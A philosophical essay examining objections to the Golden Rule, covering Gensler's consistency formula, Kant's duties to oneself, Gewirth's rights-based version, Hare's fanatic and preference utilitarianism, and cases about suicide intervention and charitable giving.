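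William Simkulet (2014), in a review of Gensler's *Ethics and the Golden Rule*, accepts the distinction but thinks Gensler's wording obscures it. In one of Gensler's examples, a drug addict asks you to steal pills for her. If you were addicted and had just asked for pills, you would probably consent to someone bringing them, so a rule based on what you "consent to" in the same situation seems to require you to steal them. Gensler replies that people who reason this way have misapplied the rule. Simkulet thinks the rule itself is at fault, and proposes that you should treat others as you now want them to treat you if you are ever in their situation.

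Simkulet is right that Gensler's short formula is ambiguous about when the consent takes place. But the proposed replacement has a different problem, because it requires an action instead of forbidding a combination of act and attitude. Someone who currently wanted others to kill him, even if he were in Ruth's situation, would again have to kill her. The formula therefore needs to refer to a present attitude and forbid a combination.

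Gensler proposes four steps for applying the test: know, imagine, test for consistency and act. Ruth first finds out what she can about Martin's condition and what would happen if she stopped him or left him alone. She then imagines what each would be like for him. She asks whether she is now willing for someone to treat her that way if she were in his situation, and she acts only in ways that pass. According to *The Golden Rule: Gold or Fool's Gold?*, an essay on Michael McCullough's website, these steps avoid most of the crude misuses of the rule, but probably not many people would find time for them.

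Ruth may have only a few minutes, but she can take her ignorance into account when she applies the test. If she is mistaken in sending for help, Martin may be angry with her, but they can talk about it, whereas nobody can put it right if she is mistaken in leaving him alone. She can ask which of these mistakes she would rather someone risked with her.

So far the test shows only that Ruth may stop Martin. To find out whether she must, she has to apply it to leaving him alone. If she is unwilling for everyone to leave her alone in his situation, she may not leave him alone. As with the injured stranger in the ditch, this assumes that failing to act can be a way of treating someone. She might also object to both courses, because she hates the idea of strangers taking charge of her as much as the idea of dying alone. The formula then forbids both until she changes one of her attitudes, and she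 cannot work out from it which one to change.

The Center for Practical Bioethics' *Ethics Dispatch* (2019) describes a study of 515 people whom others had prevented from killing themselves. After 26 years, 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. The *Dispatch* also cites an argument that the vast majority of people who survive a suicide attempt are thankful for their treatment. This gives Ruth good reason to expect that if she stops Martin tonight, he will not kill himself later, though she cannot know what he will think next year.

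On the general reading, she can also ask what standard she wants others to apply to her own wishes. She probably wants people to take her wishes seriously, but to give more weight to those she has held for most of her life than to those of a few terrible weeks. By that standard, Martin's forty years of wanting to live count for more than what he says tonight. This reasoning has the advantage of relying on his wishes as well as hers.

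However, his earlier wishes might support the opposite conclusion. In an advance directive, people state which medical treatments they would refuse in some future condition, so it records the patient's own attitude towards that condition beforehand. The Center for Practical Bioethics cites an argument that emergency physicians should not follow such a directive when a physically healthy patient has attempted suicide, or when the patient has a diagnosed mental illness.

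Suppose Martin signed a directive years ago, when he was happy, refusing all treatment after a suicide attempt. A doctor applying Gensler's formula considers whether she now accepts being treated in the same situation, having signed the same directive. If she does, she may treat Martin. A doctor who regards such decisions as private and would object to being treated may not. The formula therefore gives opposite answers about the same patient, depending on the doctor. It also gives no reason to rely on a doctor's view of an imagined situation when Martin has recorded his own view of his actual situation.

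### Duties to oneself

Kant's complaint is about how Martin treats himself. Kant's first example of a duty in the *Groundwork* (4:421–422) concerns a man whom misfortunes have driven to despair, but who can still ask whether suicide would violate his duty to himself. His maxim is to shorten his life, out of self-love, if he expects more misery than pleasure from it. Kant argues that this could not be a universal law of nature, because self-love exists to make people preserve their lives, and a nature in which the same feeling led them to end their lives would contradict itself. Kant returns to the example at 4:429, just before the footnote on the Golden Rule, and argues that the man would be using himself merely as a means to keep his condition tolerable until the end of his life.

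*Suicide and Homicide*, a paper on symmetries in Kant's ethics, explains that Kant assesses the maxim behind an act, so whether a particular suicide is wrong depends on why the person did it. It also finds that duties to oneself and duties to others are symmetrical, since both require people to honour human value. Kant can therefore answer the worry about killing by saying that Martin's despair lowers neither his own worth nor Ruth's, so it cannot make either life disposable. A defender of the Golden Rule has no comparable reply, because the rule starts from what Martin wants.

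However, Kant's example does not show that the categorical imperative handles the case easily. His argument from the law of nature depends on a claim about the purpose of self-love. Someone who thinks self-love aims at a good life, not just a long one, will see no contradiction. Like the Golden Rule, Kant's test produces the answer he wants only with an additional premise.

A rule about treating others also does not obviously need to cover duties to oneself. Kant was looking for a supreme principle that would account for every duty, and this gap disqualifies the Golden Rule as that principle. The gap is also a fair objection to anyone who calls the rule the whole of morality. But nobody faults contract law for leaving out theft, and someone who uses the Golden Rule only to decide how to treat other people can accept that it leaves out duties to oneself.

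How much the Golden Rule leaves out depends on what duties to oneself there are. *Kantian duties to the self explained and defended* separates duties to oneself from duties to others that affect how people treat themselves. For example, a pilot owes it to other people to stay sober before a flight. The Golden Rule covers duties of this kind, because the pilot can imagine being a passenger. If Martin has a young daughter, the rule also gives him a reason to seek help for her sake, since he can ask what he accepts for a child in her situation. But this reason depends on her, so it would not support Kant's view that Martin's life matters whether or not anyone else needs him.

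The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* divides the traditional examples into self-care, which means promoting one's own interests and health, and self-respect, which concerns what is proper or dignified. The two can conflict when someone has an agonising terminal illness, because an early death might spare the person suffering but seem to violate self-respect. The conflict is so deep that many philosophers accept only one of the two kinds of duty, and others have denied that we have any duties to ourselves. Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that anyone who is owed a duty can release the person who owes it. If Martin owed a duty to himself, he could release himself whenever he liked, so the duty would not bind him.

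Gensler extends the rule to cover self-harm. In the self-regard form, you imagine someone you care about doing to themselves what you are doing to yourself, and ask whether you are willing for that to happen. This can work because many people are kinder to those they love than to themselves. If Martin imagines Ruth in his situation, he will probably want someone to sit with her and get her to a doctor, so he should accept the same help for himself.

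The self-regard form follows from conscientiousness and impartiality by the same steps as the Golden Rule. Martin will not harm himself unless he believes it is all right, he will not believe this unless he believes it would be all right for Ruth in the same situation, and he will not believe that unless he is willing for her to do it. But this form applies the two requirements to how he treats himself, not others, so it does not show that the Golden Rule itself contains a duty to oneself. It also has the usual weakness of a consistency test, since someone who would accept the death of a loved one in the same situation passes.

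### Informed and rational wishes

Martin's wish to die is a problem only because the rule applies to whatever he wishes. One of the oldest repairs limits it to good wishes. According to a chronology by Gensler, which Kamran Mofid's *Guest Blog* reproduces, Augustine made perhaps the first objection to the Golden Rule, that if we want others to get us drunk, the rule seems to require us to get them drunk. His solution was in effect to apply the rule only to the good things we want for ourselves. This solves the drinking case, but people must know that drunkenness is not good before they can use the rule.

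A more modest repair is to base the rule on the wishes people would have if they knew the facts. Gensler imagines a woman, Electra, who believes that electric shocks are pleasant and therefore wants to give them to others. Once someone shows her that they hurt, her wish disappears. Martin may also have false beliefs, such as that nobody would miss him, that he will never work again, or that he will always feel as he does now. If he would stop wanting to die once he saw that these beliefs were false, a rule based on informed wishes would exclude his present wish.

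Some people would still want to die if they knew all the facts. A woman in the last weeks of a painful illness may understand her condition perfectly. But her wish depends on her illness, and she can consistently object to anyone killing her if she were healthy, so her wish does not put anyone else in danger. The informed version has real difficulty only with people, such as Mona, whose attitude would be the same in every situation.

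Mona's self-hatred may rest partly on false beliefs, but correcting them might not be enough. Gensler suggests helping her understand why she hates herself, see her good points in a more balanced way and, if she is religious, appreciate that God loves her. This advice is sensible, but it goes beyond informing her. When Gensler adds "a healthy self-love" to what the rule needs, the word "healthy" implies that people ought to care about their own good. A person who accepts this already has much of what the rule was supposed to provide.

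The same question arises for versions that require rational wishes, such as Parfit's. If being rational means only being informed, consistent and imaginative, a rational person could still want to die and could accept death in every other situation as well. On this definition, the rule judges people by attitudes they could really have, but it does not guarantee that killing is wrong. If being rational also includes caring about one's own life, the definition excludes the wish to die, and the rule does guarantee that killing is wrong. But that conclusion then depends mostly on the judgment that life is worth caring about.

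### Rights in place of wishes

If every way of improving people's wishes has this drawback, it may be better to stop relying on wishes. Neil Duxbury (2009), in *Golden Rule Reasoning, Moral Judgment, and Law*, defends the rule as a principle of fairness that does not depend on the desires of either agents or recipients. Alan Gewirth's earlier paper "The Golden Rule Rationalized" (1978) similarly replaces wishes with rights, so that people should treat others as they themselves have a right to be treated by others.

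This requires an account of which rights people have, and Gewirth derives one from the nature of action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* summarises the argument:

1. Everyone who acts has a purpose and wants to achieve it.
2. Nobody can generally succeed in acting without freedom and well-being.
3. Everyone who acts must therefore claim a right to freedom and well-being.
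4. The reason for this claim is simply that one is an agent with purposes.
5. The same reason applies to every other agent, so each must accept that all agents have these rights.

Gewirth concludes that people must act in accord with the rights of others as well as their own. In Martin's case, this has a clear advantage over Gensler's formula. Killing Ruth would destroy her freedom and well-being, so Martin may not do it, whether or not he would accept the same for himself. The same conclusion follows for Mona and the masochist.

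Gewirth has to show, however, that Martin must claim these rights. Martin's purpose is to end his life, and he does not need lasting well-being to achieve it. Gewirth can reply that Martin needs some freedom and well-being as long as he acts, and that his purposes may change. A more basic worry is that needing something does not normally give a person a right to it. A runner may need her rival to fall in order to win, but she has no right to this. Gewirth must reply that freedom and well-being are different because no agent can do without them. That makes it irrational for agents to be indifferent to losing them, but it does not clearly put anyone else under an obligation.

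*Reason and Morality: A Critique of Alan Gewirth's Argument for an Egalitarian Morality* attacks the fourth step, arguing that Gewirth has not ruled out narrower grounds for the claim than being an agent. If people could rationally base their claims on some quality that only a few agents have, universalizing those claims would be consistent but would give rights only to those few.

Even if Gewirth's argument succeeds, the Golden Rule may add little to it. *The Golden Rule as It Ought to Be* argues that many philosophers have in effect replaced the rule with an instruction to do what is objectively right and be perfectly rational about it, citing Gewirth's paper as an example. Ruth's right to life determines what Martin may do before he imagines himself in her place. The rule contributes only universalizability, the requirement to grant others the rights one claims for oneself. Tapper similarly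 asked Singer why people who already have standards need the rule.

*The Golden Rule as It Ought to Be* presents the rule as a way for imperfect people to become more reasonable by comparing their wishes with those of others. It quotes Wattles's remark that the rule cannot be the sole basis of ethics because it "cannot operate in a value vacuum". It replies that there is no such vacuum, since every action affirms the value of human agency. Martin is a difficult case for this reply too, because he would be acting to end his agency. A defender could say that Martin still values his power to choose, but he might value it only because it lets him die.

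Gewirth's version also helps Ruth less with the phone call than it helps Martin with the question of killing. Martin has a right to freedom, which she infringes if she sends an ambulance against his will. He also has a right to well-being, and if she does nothing, he will lose his well-being and all his future freedom. To decide between these rights, she needs to know how free a choice made in despair is, and whether Martin can give up his right to well-being by making such a choice. She could ask how she would want others to weigh her own rights if she were in his state, but then she would be relying on her wishes again.

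## The fanatic who would accept the same harm

Someone in despair might accept being killed because he no longer cares about his life, but a fanatic may care about his life a great deal and still accept losing it for an ideal he cares about more. If he would accept the harm he does to others, the Golden Rule seems to give him no reason to stop. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) built his moral theory on a kind of Golden Rule argument and recognised that a fanatic could escape it.

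### The creditor who is also a debtor

Hare's argument in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) depends on two claims about moral language. The first is that moral judgments are prescriptive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare held that "A ought to do X" entails the imperative "Let A do X", so nobody can sincerely make the judgment without an overriding desire that A do X. The second is that moral judgments are universalizable, a claim Gensler also uses. A universal principle can be very specific. "Always give true evidence on oath" is just as universal as "Always tell the truth", although it is more specific.

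In Hare's example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison to make them pay. B would like to jail A. If he says only "Let me put A into prison", Hare's argument does not touch him. If he says that he *ought* to jail A, it runs as follows:

1. B judges that he ought to put A in prison for not paying.
2. He must then accept that anyone in his position ought to do the same to a debtor who does not pay.
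3. C is in that position towards B, so B must accept that C ought to put him in prison.
4. Because "ought" prescribes, B must accept the imperative "Let C put me into prison."
5. He is not willing to accept this, so he must withdraw his original judgment.

C makes the example vivid, but the argument does not depend on him. *Logic Fact and representation*, a study of Hare's moral philosophy, points out that B only has to consider a hypothetical case in which he is the debtor, with A's characteristics and wishes. B therefore cannot escape the argument by restricting his principle to red-haired creditors with three daughters, knowing that C is bald and childless. He would still have to accept that such a creditor should jail him if he were the debtor.

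The fourth step is open to doubt. *Logic Fact and representation* objects that when we say what a third person ought to do, we do not seem to be telling anyone to do anything. If you tell Mary that her husband ought to surprise her with flowers, you are not asking Mary to arrange it. B might also think that C ought to jail him, and hope that C forgets. Hare could reply that prescribing something only means wanting it to happen. But then it is less obvious why a moral judgment must involve wanting the act to happen, since people often admit they ought to do something and make no effort to do it. Hare explained these cases as psychological incapacity, or as a weakened use of "ought" that no longer fully prescribes.

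Even if the fourth step holds, B can jail A without contradicting himself. He can stop making moral judgments about it and do what he wants. He can also deny both that he ought to jail A and that he ought not to, which leaves him with no imperative to reject. Gensler's version of the argument covers this second escape because it starts from the belief that an act is all right.

Hare compared his method with Karl Popper's account of science, in which researchers test a hypothesis by looking for observations that would refute it. In Hare's method, a moral principle fails when the person testing it cannot accept what it implies for a particular case, though someone with different desires might accept the same implication.

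### The consistent Nazi

Suppose B believes that debts are sacred and that people who default on them deserve prison. When someone reminds him that he owes money to C, he says, "Then let C jail me too." If he means it, he passes the test, and A goes to prison.

Hare called such a person a fanatic, meaning someone so committed to an ideal that he will sacrifice other people's interests to it, and his own if necessary. *Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of Hare's *Freedom and Reason* (1963), takes fascism as its main example. A Nazi wants to exterminate the Jews because they do not fit his ideal of a good person or a good society. Oliveira (2021) writes in *Fanático moral* that a consistent Nazi who saw irrefutable proof that he and his family were Jewish would have to accept going to the extermination camps with them. If he accepts this, he has met the demand of universalizability and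 made no mistake in his use of moral language.

A Nazi can easily say this when he is sure no such proof exists. B really does owe money to C, whereas the Nazi risks nothing by saying he would board the train. The test therefore depends on his honesty and imagination, and so does Hare's first answer. Oliveira sets out Hare's distinction between impure and pure fanatics. Impure fanatics reason badly, are wrong about the facts or fail to imagine what their victims go through. A Nazi who believes in a Jewish conspiracy is impure, and might abandon his ideal if he learned the truth. A pure fanatic makes none of these mistakes and still keeps his ideal.

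In 1963 Hare did not claim that logic could refute a pure fanatic. He thought it enough that, people and the world being as they are, hardly anybody would take the fanatic's way of escape "with his eyes open". The few pure fanatics could do little harm alone, but they become dangerous when they leave out facts, spread lies and stir up emotions until ordinary people behave as fanatics too. Hare hoped that a better understanding of moral argument would protect people against this.

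This is a plausible account of how fanatical movements recruit, but it does not show that the pure fanatic is wrong. Hare himself wrote that it would be "a scandal if no arguments could be brought" against someone who trampled on other people's interests for the sake of an ideal. Pure fanatics may also be less rare than the Nazi example suggests, because their ideals need not be so monstrous. A creditor with B's views, for example, might be willing to go to prison for his own debts.

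The philosopher Iain King raises a similar difficulty with suicide missions. A bomber who blows himself up on a bus accepts his own death, so on the literal reading of the Golden Rule, he is treating the passengers as he accepts being treated. But he chose to die for a cause he believes in, while the passengers made no such choice and may never have heard of it. On the same-situation reading, he must therefore accept that it would be permissible to kill him for this cause if he were a passenger who did not share it. Some bombers would object to that, and for them the rule forbids the attack. But one who sincerely says, "If I were an unbeliever, I would deserve it too," is a fanatic of Hare's kind. Suicide missions show that some people care more about a cause than about staying alive, but not that such fanatics are common.

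### The search for a hidden inconsistency

The Nazi believes that everyone of a certain ancestry should die, applies this to himself and wants someone to carry it out. These attitudes are consistent with each other, so he passes a consistency test. To show that he is inconsistent, a critic has to find another of his commitments that conflicts with these attitudes.

Oliveira examines the Nazi's attitude to his opponents. If the Nazi may persecute Jews because of his ideal, it seems that anti-Nazis may persecute him because of theirs. If he agrees, he treats both ideals as valid for those who hold them, which no fanatic would do. If he disagrees, he must either give up universalizability or claim that his ideal is objectively true, but Hare denied that there are any moral facts.

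Oliveira illustrates the argument with three imaginary groups. The Alphas enslave the Betas, who enslave the weaker Gammas. The Betas complain to the Alphas that slavery breaks up families and works people to death, and the Alphas are persuaded and stop. When the Gammas make the same complaint to the Betas, the Betas ignore it.

The Betas are inconsistent, but they are not fanatics in Hare's sense, because they refuse to accept slavery for themselves, whereas the Nazi accepts death for himself. Universalizability requires him to apply his own principle to every similar case, but not to accept other people's principles. He can therefore condemn the anti-Nazis without contradiction, since they persecute people for a different reason. On Hare's theory a moral judgment is mainly a prescription, so a Nazi can make one without moral facts, just as a liberal can.

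*The Golden Rule as It Ought to Be* looks for the inconsistency in the value people place on their own power to act. It describes two imaginary "virtuous tyrants", X and Y, who agree that domination is the highest expression of rational agency. Each respects the other's efforts to enslave or kill him. The paper presents them as a problem for Kant's categorical imperative, but they also pass a role-reversal test, because each accepts the treatment he tries to inflict on the other.

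The paper's reply is that the tyrants contradict themselves. By choosing how to act, a tyrant X shows that he values his own capacity for action. If he also values another person Y's aim of enslaving or killing him, he is also committed to opposing that capacity.

A boxer, however, values staying conscious and still respects her opponent's attempt to knock her out. She accepts it as part of a contest she values, and does everything she can to defeat it. X can take the same attitude to Y. He can also value his agency without putting it above everything else. If every action committed people to putting their own agency first, a firefighter who ran into a burning building would be contradicting herself. The paper's case against the tyrants therefore needs the further premise that nobody may risk their agency for the sake of domination, which the tyrants reject.

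The tyrants are a weaker objection to the Golden Rule than the Nazi. Both tyrants have agreed to the contest, like duellists, and some people would see nothing wrong with letting them go ahead. But if they enslave someone who never agreed, they must consider whether they would accept slavery in that person's position. A tyrant who would accept it raises the same problem as the Nazi.

### Taking on other people's preferences

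In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to show that even a pure fanatic cannot reject the argument. He added a claim about what it takes to know another person's state of mind, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard named the conditional reflection principle. As Oliveira explains it, I cannot fully know someone's suffering and preferences unless I now have equally strong preferences about what should happen to me if I were in their place, with their preferences.

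To see how this works, suppose that B's wish to jail A has a strength of 4 and A's wish to stay free has a strength of 9. (The numbers are invented.)

1. To decide what he ought to do, B must know the relevant facts, including what prison would be like for A.
2. If he fully knows this, he now has a preference, with a strength of 9, that nobody jail him if he were A.
3. His judgment must be universal, so it has to cover the case in which he is A as well as the actual one.
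4. He therefore has a preference of 4 in favour of jailing the debtor and a preference of 9 against it.
5. He settles this conflict as he would settle any conflict among his own preferences, and the stronger one wins.

B can no longer say that he ought to jail A. The conflict between the two people has become a conflict among B's own preferences. If A has children who would suffer while he was in prison, B must take on their preferences in the same way, which is how the argument includes third parties.

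Hare treats an ideal as one more preference. Its weight depends on how many people hold it and how strongly, and a Nazi who lets his ideal override stronger preferences because it is *his* ideal is guilty of a kind of egoism. On Oliveira's account, the Nazi can either admit that his ideal is weaker than the combined wishes of the people he wants to kill, in which case he must give it up, or insist that his ideal, together with the same ideal in other Nazis, is stronger. If that were true, Hare's theory would imply that they should carry it out, so the Nazi would not be an exception to the theory. He can still refuse to make moral judgments at all, but he then gives up the claim that the Jews ought to die.

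The second half of the dilemma is alarming because many weak preferences can outweigh one strong one. If a victim's wish to live has a strength of 1,000, and each persecutor's wish to see him dead has a strength of 1, then 1,001 persecutors would outweigh him. Hare thought it very unlikely that fanatics would ever have preferences strong enough to win, and Oliveira adds that the count can include everyone affected indirectly. But those people might side with the persecutors. Most of us would also say that a wish to see someone dead because of his ancestry deserves no weight, however many people share it.

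Hare could avoid this result by counting only people's preferences about their own lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he sometimes asks only for impartiality between interests, and that *Moral Thinking* leaves the question of which preferences to count as "unfinished business". Counting only preferences about one's own experiences would exclude the Nazi's ideal, but also the pharaoh Cheops's wish for a big funeral, since he would not be alive to experience it. Hare could instead count all preferences that refer essentially to the person who has them, which would include Cheops's wish. Having to make such a choice is awkward for a theory that he meant to derive from the logic of moral words.

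### Whether knowing means wanting

The second step is the hardest to accept. I may know how badly Napoleon wanted to win at Waterloo and still be glad that he lost. I may even want anyone like Napoleon to lose, including myself if I were Napoleon. Hare answers that the word "I" is partly prescriptive. When I suppose that I am Napoleon, I already want his wishes satisfied in that imagined case, other things being equal.

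The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this solution elegant and audacious, but doubts that it gives Hare what he needs. If I identify with Napoleon completely, I cannot want him to lose in the case where I am him, so I cannot prescribe that all men like him should lose. Hare needs a weaker identification, in which Napoleon's wishes count for exactly as much as anyone else's of the same strength. It is hard to see how the logic of "ought" and "I" could prove that this is the right degree of identification.

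It is also questionable whether "I might be Napoleon" describes a real possibility. Zeno Vendler argued that "I" may only point to whoever is speaking, and that this does not establish that there is a pure subject who could occupy any role. Hare even said that he could consider situations in which he was a stove or a mountain, though he could not care what happened to him in them. Imagining what being Napoleon was like would be simpler, but Hare needs a case in which I really am someone just like Napoleon, so that what I prescribe for such people applies to me.

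Hare's principle also changes the case of the father whose two-year-old plays with electrical outlets. In Gensler's version, the father's present willingness was enough for the punishment to pass the test. Hare's principle requires him to take on the child's dislike of punishment at full strength. He may still decide to punish, since the child will later want to be alive and uninjured. But he has to justify the punishment by the preferences of the child and other people, and his present willingness is no longer enough.

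Even if full knowledge did produce matching preferences, they might not motivate anyone to act. B may sincerely prefer that nobody jail him if he were A. But he is not A, and he wants his money. Universalizability requires him to make the same judgment about both cases, but it is less clear that it requires him to care about them equally.

The last step, weighing preferences only by their strength, needs separate support. Oliveira notes that people could accept Hare's 1963 account of moral language without agreeing to give everyone's preferences equal weight, and that his later argument rules this out only if the conditional reflection principle is correct. Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, concluded that a tight case for Hare's position would take "more than the analysis of concepts". Hare's later theory looks rather like the theories he criticised in 1963 for trying to establish substantial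 moral judgments from the uses of words.

The fanatic can reject the last step too. He thinks his ideal would matter even if nobody wanted it, so he has no reason to accept a method that measures its importance by how strongly he wants it. A defender of the Golden Rule can still say that the fanatic is wrong because his victims' lives matter more than his ideal. That is surely right, but it is a moral premise, and someone who already accepts it does not need the consistency test to see what is wrong with the Nazi.

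### From the Golden Rule to utilitarianism

If Hare's 1981 argument succeeds, the Golden Rule becomes a form of preference utilitarianism, in which the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects, weighted by their strength. The agent's own wishes were supposed to be the standard for conduct, but they become one set among many. The result is close to the Platinum Rule, except that it covers third parties and allows one person's wishes to outweigh another's. Nadia should give Owen her car if he wants it more than she does, unless a general practice of giving up property on these terms would leave people worse off.

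Applying this version properly would take far more knowledge than most people have. B would have to fully represent the preferences of everyone A's imprisonment would affect, and Eyal and colleagues found that people predict even their partners' opinions poorly. Hare did not expect anyone to reason this way all the time. *Logic Fact and representation* describes his distinction between critical thinking, which relies only on logic and the facts, and intuitive thinking, in which people follow moral principles they already hold. Critical thinking can serve as a criterion of rightness even if few people can do it well. For everyday decisions, people would need simpler principles, which might include the ordinary Golden Rule.

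## Charity: wanting no help, and wanting too much

The ordinary Golden Rule bases how much someone should give on what they would want from others, so it can require too little or too much. Someone who wants nothing from other people seems to owe them nothing, while a person who would like a stranger's whole fortune seems to owe strangers everything. In Hare's later theory, the amount depends instead on weighing the preferences of everyone the gift affects.

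### The man who asks for nothing

Victor is sixty, healthy and rich, and prides himself on never having asked a neighbour for a favour. Irene, who lives next door, comes home from hospital and asks him to fetch her shopping for two weeks. He refuses, and points out that he would never ask her to fetch his.

Victor is the kind of person Kant describes in the footnote, who would gladly go without help if that excused him from helping others. He wants no favours, so on the literal reading of the Golden Rule he owes none. The negative form doesn't require him to help either, because he doesn't mind other people refusing to help him.

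Kant thought the categorical imperative required such a man to help others. The fourth example in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (4:423) concerns someone who is doing well and sees others struggling with hardships that he could ease. He resolves not to take anything from them or envy them, but not to help them either. Kant grants that humanity could survive if this were a law of nature, and would even do better than in a world where people chatter about sympathy and cheat one another whenever they can. But Kant argues that the man cannot will such a law, because he may one day need other people's love and sympathy, and the law would leave him no hope of receiving them.

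Kant thinks nobody can will a world without help, yet the footnote mentions many people who would gladly agree to one. The two claims are compatible if people agree because of what they want today, whereas willing a law involves everything they will ever aim at. A translator's note in the *Groundwork* supports this reading. According to the note, Kant's argument works because every rational being pursues its own happiness and therefore also wants the voluntary help it needs to achieve it.

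A defender of the Golden Rule can appeal to the future in the same way. Victor wants no help this week, but he might want someone to fetch his shopping if he broke his hip, and the rule can take that wish into account. *Parfit and Kant on Impartiality* (2012), a critical commentary on a draft of Parfit's book, describes a version of the rule that makes this explicit. Under this version, we should treat others as we would choose to have them treat us if we had the choice and were rational. A rational person would presumably consider future needs as well as present ones.

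Victor may answer that he has thought about this and can afford a nurse and a driver. He believes a lifetime of doing favours would be a greater burden than the small risk of needing one and not getting it. Parfit (2002) discusses a theory on which people have most reason to do whatever is best for themselves. On that theory, Victor could rationally choose a world in which nobody helps anybody, and he would escape both Kant's argument and the Golden Rule's version of it. The commentary replies that people cannot opt out of wishing for help, even if they are convinced they will never need it. Victor could collapse on an empty road, where his money is useless and only a passing stranger can save him. But this shows only that he is taking a risk, and he may be willing to take it.

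On the same-situation reading, Victor has to ask whether he accepts a neighbour refusing him if he were in Irene's situation, just out of hospital, unable to carry a bag and with no money for a driver. Irene lacks his health and wealth, so they are irrelevant, and so is how likely he is to need help. Parfit made a related criticism of Kant, which the commentary calls "non-reversibility". Some people can do things to others that nobody can do to them, so they may have nothing to fear if everyone acts as they do. Kant's test is to ask what would happen if everyone did that, whereas the Golden Rule requires each person to ask, "What if someone did that to me?"

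The commentary defends Kant by redescribing the maxim as one of exploiting other people's weaknesses in order to master them. Someone who acts on that maxim cannot will that everyone do the same, since everyone is weaker than somebody in some respect. This may be a good answer to a bully, but it does not fit Victor, who just does not want to fetch Irene's shopping. In his case the Golden Rule does better than Kant's fourth example.

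Asking what would happen if everyone did the same also creates a puzzle about charity. If everyone followed the maxim "Give to the poor", there would soon be no poor people left, so the maxim seems to fail one version of Kant's test. Parfit accepts Christine Korsgaard's answer that ending poverty would achieve the maxim's aim, not defeat it. The puzzle does not arise for the Golden Rule, because applying it only involves imagining being on the receiving end of a single act.

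Victor can still escape if he admires self-reliance so much that he would accept a refusal even in Irene's place. He is then a fanatic in Hare's sense, though a much less frightening one than the Nazi. Kant has another argument against him in the *Groundwork* (4:430), which is that each human being is an end in itself, and anyone who fully recognises this must, as far as possible, adopt other people's ends as their own. This argument does not depend on what Victor wants, so he cannot escape it by wanting no help. But it depends on the premise that Irene's ends make a claim on him, which he will probably deny.

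The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, largely agreed with Kant's conclusion about helping others but did not fully accept the arguments for it. Sidgwick derived the duty from a separate principle, that one person's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe. He placed the Golden Rule under justice, as a ban on treating people differently without a reason. On this view, the rule cannot make Victor generous because the duty to help others comes from a different principle.

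### The aunt, the infant and the stranger

In an answer on the website AskPhilosophers, the philosopher Thomas Pogge (2011) gives three examples in which the rule seems to require too much. A greedy adolescent would like his rich aunt to leave him her money, so he must apparently write a will in her favour. A mother wants her infant son to suck at her breast, so she must suck at his. Most of us would like other people to do us "myriad kindnesses", so we must do just as many for them.

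The literal reading gives absurd results in the will and breastfeeding cases because it requires people to return the same act even when they differ in ways that matter. Sidgwick noted that differences in two people's natures or circumstances may make it wrong for A to treat B as B rightly treats A. The same-situation reading takes these differences into account. If the boy imagines being a wealthy woman with a penniless nephew, he is unlikely to object that the nephew has not left her his bicycle.

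The kindnesses are harder to dismiss, because they can arise between two adults in much the same circumstances. Some require almost nothing of the giver. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of telling someone how much their support meant during a difficult time, and points out that kind words are free. But I would also like a stranger to give me all his money, so if the rule tells me to do whatever I would like done to me, I must give him all of mine.

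In Luke's Gospel, the verse just before the Golden Rule tells people to give to everyone who asks (6:30), which suggests that Jesus might have accepted a demanding version of the rule. The Encyclopedia replies that the rule neither mentions nor implies generosity, and that aiding the poor and turning the other cheek are separate precepts. They are separate, but the positive form of the rule does imply generosity if "as you would have them do to you" covers everything you would like. To avoid this, a defender needs a narrower account of which wishes count.

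### Liking, expecting and accepting

Clara takes home $4,000 a month and spends $3,000 of it on rent, food and bills. Dev, a courier she knows slightly, needs $600 to repair his van by Friday or he will lose his job. He has no savings and nobody else to ask.

If Clara asks what she would want in Dev's place, she would want her whole pay of $4,000, since it would pay for the van and a good deal else. No smaller gift would then satisfy the rule. She would also like $4,000 from everyone she meets, so she owes each of them her whole pay, but she has nothing left after giving it to Dev. On this interpretation, nobody can follow the rule for more than one recipient.

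Clara could instead ask what she would expect from someone with her income. If this means what she predicts he would do, the rule just repeats local habits, and in a stingy town she owes nothing. It is more promising to ask what she could reasonably expect of him. Sidgwick quotes the "Rule of Equity" of Samuel Clarke, an earlier English moralist, and calls it the Golden Rule "precisely stated". Under this rule, if I judge it reasonable for someone else to do something for me, I also declare it reasonable for me to do the same for him in a like case. Clara does not think a near-stranger should hand over his whole pay, so she need not hand over hers. She owes whatever amount she thinks would be reasonable, whether that is $200 or nothing.

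This interpretation is weak because the word "reasonable", more than the rule itself, determines what we should do. Leibniz raised this difficulty in *New Essays* early in the eighteenth century. We would like more than our share, but it doesn't follow that we should give other people more than theirs. If we reply that the rule applies only to a just will, we first need an account of what makes a will just, so the rule cannot be our standard. Tapper suggests a wording with the same drawback, that we should do to others those acts of justice and benevolence that we would want done to us. This no longer tells Clara to give away everything she would like to receive, but to follow it she must already know how much benevolence requires.

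Leibniz concluded that the real point of the rule is that people judge more fairly when they adopt other people's point of view. Giving involves two points of view, and the greedy version of the rule uses only the recipient's. Clara can also imagine being the giver, and she would not accept that she owed everything she had to someone who asked for it. She therefore cannot claim that anyone owes her that much, however much she would like it. Before he speaks to her, Dev can likewise ask himself whether he would accept his own request if he had her pay and her bills. A request for $4,000 would probably fail this test, while one for $600 might pass.

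Considering only the giver's side would be just as lopsided, because Clara might prefer to give nothing and conclude that she owes nothing. She has to imagine herself as both the giver and the recipient.

We can use Gensler's formula to do this for any particular amount. Clara may give Dev only $200 if she accepts that someone with her income would give her only $200 when she needed $600 to keep her job. As in the chess example, accepting this means not objecting to it, so she can accept it and still be disappointed. Gensler answers the worry that the rule turns people into doormats in the same way. Tapper reports that Gensler thinks we may refuse unreasonable requests if we are willing for others to refuse us in similar circumstances.

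Suppose Clara, in Dev's place, would object to getting less than $600 from someone who would otherwise spend the money on a weekend away. Then she must give Dev the $600. Another donor with the same income might object only to a flat refusal, and could give $50 without violating the formula. The formula requires each donor to be consistent but allows them to give very different amounts.

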